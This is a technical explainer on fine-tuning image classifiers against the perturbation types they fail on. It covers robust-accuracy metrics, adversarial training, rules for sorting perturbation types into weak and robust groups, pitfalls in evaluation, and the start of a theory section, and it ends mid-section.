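# Fine-tuning a classifier on the perturbation types it fails on: how the weak types are chosen, what carries over to unseen attacks, and the cost in clean accuracy

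## Perturbations, robust accuracy and the test-and-retrain procedure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most of the research described here deals with image classifiers, which take the colour values of an image's pixels and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Modern image classifiers are neural networks. During training, an optimisation routine adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network's labels match the correct ones on a large set of example images. Such a network can label new photographs of the same kind very accurately and still mislabel photographs that have been changed in ways that would not confuse a person. How often it fails depends on the type of change. A network may still label images correctly under brighter light or JPEG compression, but mislabel nearly every image once someone adds a faint pattern of noise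 computed to cause errors.

One response is to test the trained network under many kinds of change and train it further on the ones it fails on. But extra training against one kind of change can weaken the network against another and lower its accuracy on ordinary images. It may also do nothing for changes that weren't included.

### Corruptions, attacks and size limits

A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves its correct label unchanged. A perturbation type is one family of such changes at a stated strength, such as Gaussian blur at severity 3. The strength is part of the definition because the same network can withstand a light blur and fail under a heavy one.

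Corruptions are perturbations generated without access to the model being tested. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used collection made by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts.

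An adversarial attack uses the network to choose the perturbation. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, describe the usual method, in which the attacker searches within a size limit for a change that raises the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. In the strictest tests, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters.

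Hendrycks and Dietterich measure robustness to corruptions as an average, $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$. This is the probability that classifier $f$ still returns the correct label $y$ after a corruption $c$ alters the input $x$, where $c$ is drawn from a set $C$ at roughly its real-world frequency. For attacks, the measure is instead the worst case over all perturbations within the budget.

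Fog, snow and JPEG compression exist both as common corruptions and as attacks optimised against a network, so a perturbation's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 94.4% of the unaltered images, 71.6% under common corruptions, and 0.0% under a JPEG attack optimised against it.

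For pixel noise, researchers usually state the size limit as an ℓp bound. Write the perturbation as a list of changes, one for each colour value in the image, with values running from 0 to 1. The three common bounds measure that list differently:

- ℓ∞ limits the largest single change. Every pixel may shift a little, which gives a faint grain over the whole picture.
- ℓ2 limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance. The attacker can alter a small area noticeably or a large one slightly.
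- ℓ1 limits the sum of the absolute changes. A handful of pixels can change drastically, like specks of dust on a print.

The usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ attack that shifts every value by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 limit. An ℓ1 attack can flip a dozen values from 0 to 1, and each flip is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, and a defence built for one is not guaranteed to work against the other.

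### Clean, robust, average and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share under a given perturbation type. For an attack, an input counts as correct only if the attack finds no allowed perturbation that makes the model err, so a weak attack overstates robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report an example in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training had made the gradient of their model's loss uninformative, so ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that followed the gradient made the model look more robust than it was. Attacks that needed no gradient reduced its accuracy to 52%. Many researchers now test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks, partly to avoid such overestimates.

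A list of robust accuracies, one for each perturbation type, is the model's robustness profile. There are two common ways to boil it down to a single number. Average accuracy is the mean over the types. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every type at once. They can differ enormously, as four inputs and two perturbation types are enough to show:

| Input | Under type A | Under type B | Under both |
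|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong | no |
| 2 | correct | wrong | no |
| 3 | wrong | correct | no |
| 4 | wrong | correct | no |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The average is 50% and the union is 0%, because every input has some perturbation that makes the classifier fail. Real models show a smaller gap of the same kind. Croce and Hein report a network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with robust accuracies of 48.1% for ℓ∞, 59.8% for ℓ2 and 7.7% for ℓ1. Its average is 38.5% and its union accuracy is 7.7%. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest accuracy in the profile, which is much of the reason for working on the weakest types first.

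The right summary depends on the source of the perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh regard the average as the clearest view of trade-offs between types, and the union as the more natural measure for security, since an adversary can pick whichever perturbation works on each input. The average seems more sensible for weather and camera faults, which nobody chooses.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs that an attack generates against the current model as training goes along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

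$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and $\delta$ is one of them. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the most damaging $\delta$ for a fixed model. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low even under the most damaging $\delta$.

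Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set if it falls outside. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is their evidence that PGD comes close to the worst a gradient-based attack can do, but it isn't proof, and they say that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

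The objective above covers one perturbation type. With $n$ types, each with its own set $S_i$, a natural extension gives each type a weight $w_i$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Equal weights give what Tramèr and Boneh call the "avg" strategy. (Their "max" strategy trains on whichever type does the most damage to each input.) For a corruption, a random draw replaces the inner maximum. The formula also covers two ways of favouring weak types. A hard split sets $w_i$ to zero for every type the model already withstands, so nothing in the objective maintains robustness to those types. Graded weighting trains on every type but gives the weak ones larger weights.

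### Why fine-tune an existing model

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training image needs its own attack, and each attack takes several passes through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to fine-tune for robustness, estimates that fine-tuning with the usual ten-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Training from scratch has the same multiplier but needs many more passes through the data. Long lists of perturbation types add to the computation. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on 21 attack types, which took roughly 47,000 seconds when they computed all of them at every step and about 2,400 seconds when they drew one type at a time.

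Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model, can greatly improve robustness within a few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Croce and Hein trained the network with 7.7% union accuracy for three more epochs on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, which raised its union accuracy to 42.2%. Full training with the same scheme and architecture, starting from random parameters, reached 42.4%. On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning raised several models from almost no ℓ1 robustness to robust accuracies above 24%.

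A second, more practical reason is that new attacks appear after a model is finished. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies this case. It takes a model trained against one attack, fine-tunes it on another, and evaluates the result by union accuracy.

Croce and Hein report that the same short fine-tuning gave uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy when it started from an ordinary, non-robust network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* finds that models with previous adversarial training do best when the fine-tuning budget is small. Results from three-epoch fine-tuning therefore apply mostly to models that were already robust to some type of perturbation.

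### The procedure in five steps

Put together, these pieces give a cycle of testing and retraining. Each step involves a choice that can alter the outcome.

1. Choose the perturbation types and their strengths. The choice is the list itself. After a study with 32 attacks, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) recommends a diverse range of both types and sizes. Wang and colleagues used the three ℓp attacks plus 18 others, among them optimised fog, snow and blur, and rescaled the strengths of those 18 until the starting model's accuracy under most of them lay between 20% and 60%.

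2. Measure the robustness profile. Here the choice is how hard to attack and on which images. Hendrycks and Dietterich record the clean error first and then the error for each corruption at each severity, which is a sensible order for attacks as well. The images should be different from those reserved for the final test, or the choice of weak types will already have drawn on the test data.

3. Mark the weak types. The choice is the rule, which may be a fixed pass mark or a comparison with what other models achieve, as in the scores of *MultiRobustBench* (2023).

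4. Fine-tune on the weak types. One must choose between a hard split and graded weighting, and also settle the number of epochs, the learning rate and the share of unperturbed images. Wang and colleagues ran ten epochs and gave the loss on clean images one ninth of the total weight, to keep clean accuracy from collapsing.

5. Measure everything again: the weak types, the types that were strong before, clean accuracy, and some unseen types that played no part in any earlier training. The choice is which types to hold back and how to summarise the rest. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tunes with ℓ∞ attacks alone and then tests on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and 11 common corruptions as well.

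The last step is easy to skimp on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark because they want it to measure how a network handles corruptions it hasn't seen. Test-and-retrain deliberately trains on the perturbation types the classifier failed on. Better scores on those types are therefore largely to be expected, and scores on types left out of the training are more informative.

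Perturbation strengths need similar care, because a classifier can appear weak on a type simply because the tester set its strength high. Calibration like Wang and colleagues' makes most types similarly difficult before anyone sorts them. This helps when comparing training methods, but it also removes much of the difference between types that the third step relies on.

Published methods rarely follow the five steps exactly. Croce and Hein's scheme measures, marks and trains at the same time. It keeps a running count of the model's errors under each of its two training attacks and samples the one with more errors more often. Wang and colleagues also adjust their sampling during training, but they favour types on which the loss is falling quickly and which help with other types, so a type does not get more training just because accuracy on it is low. Neither method uses a hard split, so their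 results support one only indirectly.

### Robust groups are not robust features

The words "robust" and "non-robust" already have another use in this field. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, apply them to features, by which they mean functions that turn an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. In their two-class setting, with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robust if a correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

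$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations of $x$, and the infimum picks the one that hurts most. A useful feature whose correlation an attacker can wipe out or reverse is non-robust.

Such features are real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues showed this by adding a small perturbation to each training image that made a standard network assign it to a different class, and then relabelling the image with that class. The whole set looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it did well on the original, unmodified test images, so the faint patterns must have carried information about the classes.

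A robust group is a set of perturbation types on which a particular model passes a particular test. The groups can therefore change after a single epoch of training, or without any training if someone changes the pass mark. A robust feature, by contrast, is defined by the data and the allowed perturbations, without reference to a trained model, so fine-tuning a network does not change which features are robust.

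## How perturbation types are sorted into robust and non-robust groups

A sorting rule uses a model's robustness profile to determine which perturbation types to train on. It needs only the clean accuracy $a_0$ and the robust accuracy $a_i$ on each perturbation type $i$. Different rules can produce very different groups from the same profile, and the profile itself depends on the perturbation strengths, attacks and images used to measure it.

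### Sorting rules and a worked example

There are at least four ways to split a list of types, and one common way to weight it without splitting:

- Accuracy threshold: type $i$ is weak if $a_i < \tau$, where the pass mark $\tau$ might be 60%.
- Maximum drop: type $i$ is weak if $a_0 - a_i > d$, where $d$ might be 20 points.
- Rank cut-off: type $i$ is weak if $a_i$ is among the $k$ lowest accuracies in the profile.
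- Reference model: type $i$ is weak if $(1-a_i)/(1-a_i^{\text{ref}}) > r$, where $a_i^{\text{ref}}$ is another model's accuracy on the same type. With $r = 1$, a type is weak when the model makes more errors on it than the reference does.
- Graded weight: every type stays in training, and type $i$ gets the share $w_i = (1-a_i)/\sum_j (1-a_j)$, which is proportional to its error.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an image classifier has a clean accuracy of 94% and the robust accuracies in the table. The reference model is an ordinary network with no robustness training.

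| Type | Accuracy | Reference accuracy | Below 60% | Drop over 20 points | Lowest half | Error ratio to reference | Graded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack | 3% | 0% | weak | weak | weak | 0.97 | 29.8% |
| ℓ2 attack | 35% | 20% | weak | weak | weak | 0.81 | 19.9% |
| Noise | 52% | 40% | weak | weak | weak | 0.80 | 14.7% |
| Blur | 66% | 70% | | weak | weak | 1.13 (weak) | 10.4% |
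| Elastic distortion | 70% | 75% | | weak | | 1.20 (weak) | 9.2% |
| Fog | 76% | 60% | | | | 0.60 | 7.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 82% | | | | 1.11 (weak) | 6.1% |
| Brightness | 92% | 90% | | | | 0.80 | 2.5% |

Three perturbation types are weak under a 60% accuracy threshold, and five are weak under a maximum drop of 20 points. Taking the lowest half always gives four. Comparison with the reference model gives a different three, blur, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, and the classifier's accuracy is at least 60% on each of them. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is 3%, but the attack doesn't count as weak in this comparison because the reference model does worse.

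While a model's clean accuracy stays the same, the threshold and the maximum drop are equivalent. At 94% clean accuracy, allowing a 20-point drop means requiring 74% accuracy under the perturbation. The two rules can give different results when clean accuracy changes. Suppose fine-tuning lowers this model's clean accuracy to 88% and leaves its accuracy under elastic distortion at 70%. The drop shrinks from 24 points to 18, so elastic distortion joins the robust group although the model handles it no better than before. A fixed threshold avoids that problem but is hard to meet for models that start with low clean accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, fine-tuned one such model on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The model initially labelled only 48.0% of the unperturbed images correctly, so it would have fallen below a 60% threshold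 on practically every perturbation type.

A rank cut-off always selects a group of the requested size, which is convenient when there is only enough computation for, say, four types. It selects that many even if the model has at least 90% accuracy on every type, because there is always a lowest half. The selection also depends on which other types are tested. Adding two mild corruptions to the eight types above would expand the lowest half from four types to five, and the fifth would be elastic distortion.

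Graded weighting has no cutoff, so a small difference in accuracy never determines whether a type gets any training. In the example, the three types below 60% accuracy receive 64% of the training and the other five share 36%, whereas a hard split at 60% would give those five nothing. Croce and Hein's sampling by running error counts is a graded rule.

The weights depend on how finely the list of perturbation types is divided. ImageNet-C lists Gaussian, shot and impulse noise as separate corruptions, although Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) point out in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* that they are correlated. If the example listed noise three times, each at 52%, noise would make up 34% of the training in total and the ℓ∞ share would fall to 23%.

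None of these rules depends on how much a type matters in use, so Wang and colleagues add a separate importance weight. For CIFAR-10, they weight each of the three ℓp attacks six times as heavily as each of the other 18 attacks, to represent an attacker who can alter pixels precisely. For SVHN, a set of house numbers from street-view photographs, they give the sixfold weight to snow, fog and blur. Multiplying errors by these weights can change the training shares a good deal. In the invented example, a sixfold weight on blur, fog and brightness would raise blur to 31% of the training and cut ℓ∞ to 15%.

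### Corruption error relative to a reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a reference comparison into ImageNet-C. They test each corruption at all five severities and divide the model's total error by the total error of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

$E_{s,c}^f$ is the share of images that model $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is the model's error on $c$ divided by AlexNet's, expressed as a percentage, so 100 means as many errors as AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so the same raw error is worse under brightness than under fog.

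Their results include a specific weakness of SqueezeNet, another image classifier, that can be found from the ratio. SqueezeNet's clean error of 41.8% is close to AlexNet's 43.5%, and its corruption error is between 97 and 109 on 14 of the 15 corruptions. For JPEG compression it is 134, because SqueezeNet makes far more errors than AlexNet on the same compressed images. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, ranges from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur (the effect of looking through frosted glass), so it has no weak types when AlexNet is the reference and the cut-off is 100.

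Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that misclassifies everything, which reduces the corruption error to the plain average error. This is reasonable for their purpose of putting different models on a common scale. But when perturbation types are sorted within one model, the order depends on the baseline. In the invented example, the ℓ∞ attack comes first if the baseline has 100% error, but elastic distortion comes first if the baseline is the ordinary network.

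The choice of reference model therefore needs a reason. An undefended network is a very lenient standard for attacks, because it fails almost completely under them and hardly any model does worse. The best published model for each type is a strict standard, and it shows where improvement is known to be possible.

A second version of the measure subtracts clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

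This is the maximum-drop rule with a reference model added, and it can give a different result from plain corruption error. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, plain corruption error falls from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness between the two generations of network. The later networks apparently made fewer errors on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer errors in general. The distinction matters when choosing which weaknesses to repair, since perturbation training is an odd way to fix a model that is inaccurate even on clean images.

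### Strength can move a type from one group to the other

Nearly any perturbation type can fall into either group, depending on the strength the tester chooses. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at zero strength, while a strong enough perturbation leaves nothing in the image to recognise.

Suppose the 66% for blur in the invented example is the accuracy at severity 3, and the accuracies at severities 1 to 5 are 88%, 79%, 66%, 54% and 41%. With a 60% threshold, the model is robust to blur at severities 1 to 3 and weak at 4 and 5. Each severity counts as a separate type, so blur can fall in both groups. Averaging over severities, as the corruption error does, gives 65.6%, which would put all of blur in the robust group and hide the failures at severities 4 and 5.

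For ℓp attacks, most testers use conventional limits on attack strength. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of robust models, uses established limits that are small enough for the correct label to stay the same. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Such limits make results comparable between models, but they weren't chosen to make the norms equally difficult. If a model is less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks, part of the reason may be that the ℓ∞ limit allows stronger attacks.

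### Calibrating strengths to equal difficulty

One way to remove this arbitrariness is to adjust the strength of each perturbation until all are about equally hard for the starting model. Gulshad and colleagues did this to compare training on adversarial noise with training on six other perturbations: elastic distortion, occlusion by a large dot, Gaussian noise, wave distortion, changed saturation and Gaussian blur. They objected that ImageNet-C's severity levels are not standardised across corruptions.

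The researchers started with a standard network fine-tuned on each of five image collections. They then set the parameters of each perturbation so that it lowered the network's accuracy by 10 points while keeping the images recognisable to people. The drops were nearly equal within each collection, with a standard deviation of at most 0.26 points.

After such a calibration, accuracy is almost the same under every perturbation type, so the sorting rules can't usefully separate them. The network had a clean accuracy of 81.2% on bird photographs and 87.9% on CIFAR-10, so it scored about 71% and 78% respectively under every perturbation. A 75% threshold would class every type as weak on the bird photographs and none as weak on CIFAR-10. A limit on the drop in accuracy would also class all types as weak or none. A rank cut-off would divide the types by differences of a few tenths of a percentage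 point, and graded weights would be practically equal.

When each perturbation is set to the strength at which a network loses 10 points of accuracy, the strength required shows how fragile the network is. A network that loses 10 points to a slight blur is more fragile to blur than one that loses them only to a heavy blur. But blur radius and noise level have no common unit, so the strengths alone don't show whether blur or noise is the bigger problem. To compare them, the tester needs an outside standard, such as the strengths expected in use or those at which another model loses the same 10 points.

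The band of 20% to 60% that Wang and colleagues use for their starting CIFAR-10 model is a looser calibration. To reach it, they update the strength limit of type $k$ by

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda_k + a_k)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the original limit, $a_k$ is the model's accuracy under the attack, as a fraction, and $\lambda_k$ is a number that they tune for each type. They repeat the process until the accuracy falls inside the band. With an illustrative $\lambda_k$ of 0.6, an accuracy of 80% would multiply the limit by 1.4 and an accuracy of 10% would multiply it by 0.7. Types that the model handles easily therefore become harder, and the very damaging ones become milder.

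The three ℓp limits stay at their usual values, so a profile made this way combines accuracies measured at conventional strengths, such as the one for ℓ1, with accuracies that are partly a product of the tuning, such as the one for fog.

The band also makes fixed accuracy thresholds a poor way to sort the types. A 60% threshold would label nearly every calibrated type weak by construction, and a 20% threshold would label almost none weak. A threshold in between, such as 40%, would split the types largely according to where the adjustment happened to stop. A calibration also may not carry over to another model. Wang and colleagues describe theirs for the CIFAR-10 model only, and their starting model for CIFAR-100 averaged 14.2% accuracy on the 18 rescaled attacks, below the bottom of the band.

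Calibration changes what "weak" means. A weak type at realistic strengths is one on which the model is likely to fail in use, while a weak type at calibrated strengths is one on which the model does slightly worse than on others that the tester has made about as hard. Weakness at calibrated strengths therefore gives little guidance on what needs repair. It seems better to sort at strengths that match the intended use and calibrate afterwards, if the training calls for it.

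### Weak attacks give false robustness

Measured accuracy under an attack also depends on how well the attack searches for adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues explain that exact robust accuracy is generally intractable to compute, and that any attack gives only an upper bound. Certified methods give a lower bound, but it is often far too low to use for sorting.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, show how large the error can be. They studied methods that select inputs to a network and then fine-tune it on them as a repair. In one case they started from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and used adversarial fine-tuning, choosing the inputs by neuron coverage, a measure of how many of the network's internal units a set of inputs activates. They then tested the repaired network with three attacks at the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

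| Attack | Robust accuracy of the repaired network |
|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step along the gradient | 67.9% |
| PGD, repeated steps | 68.8% |
| AutoAttack | 23.8% |

With a 60% threshold, a tester using FGSM or PGD would put this perturbation type in the robust group and stop training on it, while a tester using AutoAttack would put it in the non-robust group. The PGD figure is suspicious even without the AutoAttack result, because repeated steps should do more damage than one step, and here they did slightly less.

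The gap is smaller for models that already have good adversarial training, but it can still matter near a pass mark. Before any repair, the five robust models in the same study scored 7 to 12 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. One scored 61.5% under FGSM and 49.3% under AutoAttack, again on either side of 60%.

AutoAttack is more reliable because its four attacks search in different ways. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where the gradient is misleading. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images still classified correctly at the end.

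Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a model with 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack had lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had run. This is a warning sign, because attacks with full access to the model should normally do better than attacks without it. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Most rules would have classed the perturbation type as weak at either accuracy, but a similar error could move a model from 65% to 54%, which could change the type's group.

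### Measuring accuracy over a range of strengths

Work from 2026 addresses both the choice of strength and the quality of the attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend measuring the whole curve of accuracy against strength in place of accuracy at one fixed limit. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on each image. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest one found for image $x$, the accuracy at any strength $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that need a larger perturbation:

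$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x) > \varepsilon\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test images, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose five images have smallest ℓ2 perturbations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Accuracy is then 60% at a strength of 0.5 and 20% at a strength of 1. The same five values give the accuracy at any other strength without another attack.

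No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so Scionis and colleagues use an ensemble of attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. They start with seven attack algorithms and a fixed budget of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that yields the largest improvement per added query. This produces ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the previous one. They chose the allocations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others.

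Over whole curves, the largest ensemble was at least as effective as AutoAttack on all 13 test models for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. AutoAttack tests one strength at a time, so its curves were interpolated from ten strengths, which may explain some of the difference. The ensemble's advantage is smaller at the usual fixed limits. There it lowered measured ℓ2 accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, but AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points for ℓ∞, so there is little reason to switch for evaluations that only cover ℓ∞ at 8/255.

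The stronger argument for curves is that a ranking at one strength may not hold at another. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack accuracy at a range of ℓ2 strengths, 17 moved by at least five places. A ranking of perturbation types within one model can change in the same way, because the model's curves for two types can also cross.

One index compares the area under each curve of accuracy against attack strength with the area under a "defence frontier", which takes the best result of any model in the pool for each image. This is a reference-model rule that needs no fixed strength, and it can reverse the order of types. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against ℓ1 attacks, has robust accuracies of 51.7% for ℓ1, 62.2% for ℓ2 and 35.7% for ℓ∞ at the usual limits. With a 60% threshold, ℓ1 is weak and ℓ2 is not. On the index, the network scores 81.9% for ℓ1, 73.9% for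 ℓ2 and 43.3% for ℓ∞, so ℓ1 is its strongest norm. No other CIFAR-10 model in the pool does better on ℓ1. Whether this network needs more ℓ1 training depends on whether the goal is to reach a required accuracy or to match the best existing models.

These ensembles cover only ℓp perturbations, a narrower range than the lists of types in test-and-retrain. Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles don't faithfully evaluate models that obscure their gradients. Fog and blur need separate tests, and the five severity levels in ImageNet-C already provide a coarse curve of performance against severity for them.

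Scionis and colleagues reject an inferior model after a third of the full query budget. They can do this because the ensemble keeps the most damaging result so far, so extra queries can lower measured accuracy but never raise it. The same reasoning reduces the compute needed to sort perturbation types by a fixed pass mark. If a type's accuracy is already below the mark under a quick attack, the type is weak, because a stronger attack can't raise that accuracy. Only the types that pass need testing with stronger attacks before they go into the robust group. A rank cut-off doesn't allow this shortcut, since stronger attacks may lower some accuracies more than others and so change the ranking.

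### Sampling error and separate data

Robust accuracy is estimated from a limited number of images. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ for accuracy $a$ on $n$ images, or 1.5 points at 60% accuracy on 1,000 images, the subset size that both Ghamizi and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues use for testing. The 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way, so with a 60% threshold, a type measured between 57% and 63% could belong to either group. Using 10,000 images would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

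In the invented example, blur at 66% is safely above the 60% mark. Fog is less secure under the maximum-drop rule, because its 76% is only 2 points above the effective pass mark of 74%, and testing another thousand images might move it to the other group. It makes sense to test more images for borderline types before committing to a hard split. Graded weights largely avoid the problem, because an error of a point or two changes a type's share of training only slightly.

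The images used to sort perturbation types should also be separate from those used in the final test. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on testing deep networks and found nine that retrained a model. Seven of the nine evaluated the retrained model on the same images used to produce the retraining data. Ghamizi and colleagues evaluated retrained models both ways. One model's robust accuracy was 50.4% on independent images and 62.7% on reused ones. In the most extreme case, it was 57.6% on independent images and 96.2% on reused ones.

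Choosing weak types on the test images is a less serious mistake than training on them, but it still biases the results. Some types fall below the pass mark partly because the model happened to do badly on that sample, so their accuracy on new images will tend to be slightly higher even without fine-tuning. Comparing the original model's score on the sorting images with the fine-tuned model's score on the test images would count this gain as an effect of fine-tuning. Using separate images for fine-tuning, for sorting, and for measuring both models avoids this problem.

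### Sorting again after training

Fine-tuning can change which types belong in each group, so the tester needs to sort them again afterwards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-10 model on 11 types one after another, for three epochs each, and measured accuracy on all 11 before and after each stage. Training on a type usually improved accuracy on that type, but the changes summed over all pairs of training type and tested type were a net loss. A type that started in the robust group can therefore fall below the threshold while the model is trained on another type.

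Sorting the perturbation types again after fine-tuning requires new attacks on the fine-tuned model. Adversarial images saved from the first round may no longer fool it even if new ones easily would, so reusing them would test the model against a weak attack. The tester can reuse the corrupted images.

Keeping the pass marks and perturbation strengths fixed between rounds also helps. Even then, types may switch back and forth between groups under a hard split, as the model improves on blur but gets worse on fog, then does the reverse. Keeping some training on every type makes this less likely, but leaves less training for the weak ones.

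## Theory: why repairing one weakness can create another

Training on one perturbation type can push another into the non-robust group. A better training procedure could avoid this loss if the current procedure causes it, but not if the classification task itself makes the two kinds of robustness incompatible. Researchers have proved results about both possibilities, mostly for data or classifiers much simpler than real ones.

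### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when no classifier can do better than chance against the pair. With two classes, this means that every classifier's two robust accuracies average at most 50%. They prove that this happens in a simple artificial task that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had used to study clean accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

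In this task the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The feature $x_0$ matches the label most of the time, say 95%. Each of the other features is noisy, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. One noisy feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but thousands together are reliable. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 3$, the shift $\eta$ is only 0.03, yet the sign of the noisy features' sum matches the label for 99.9% of inputs.

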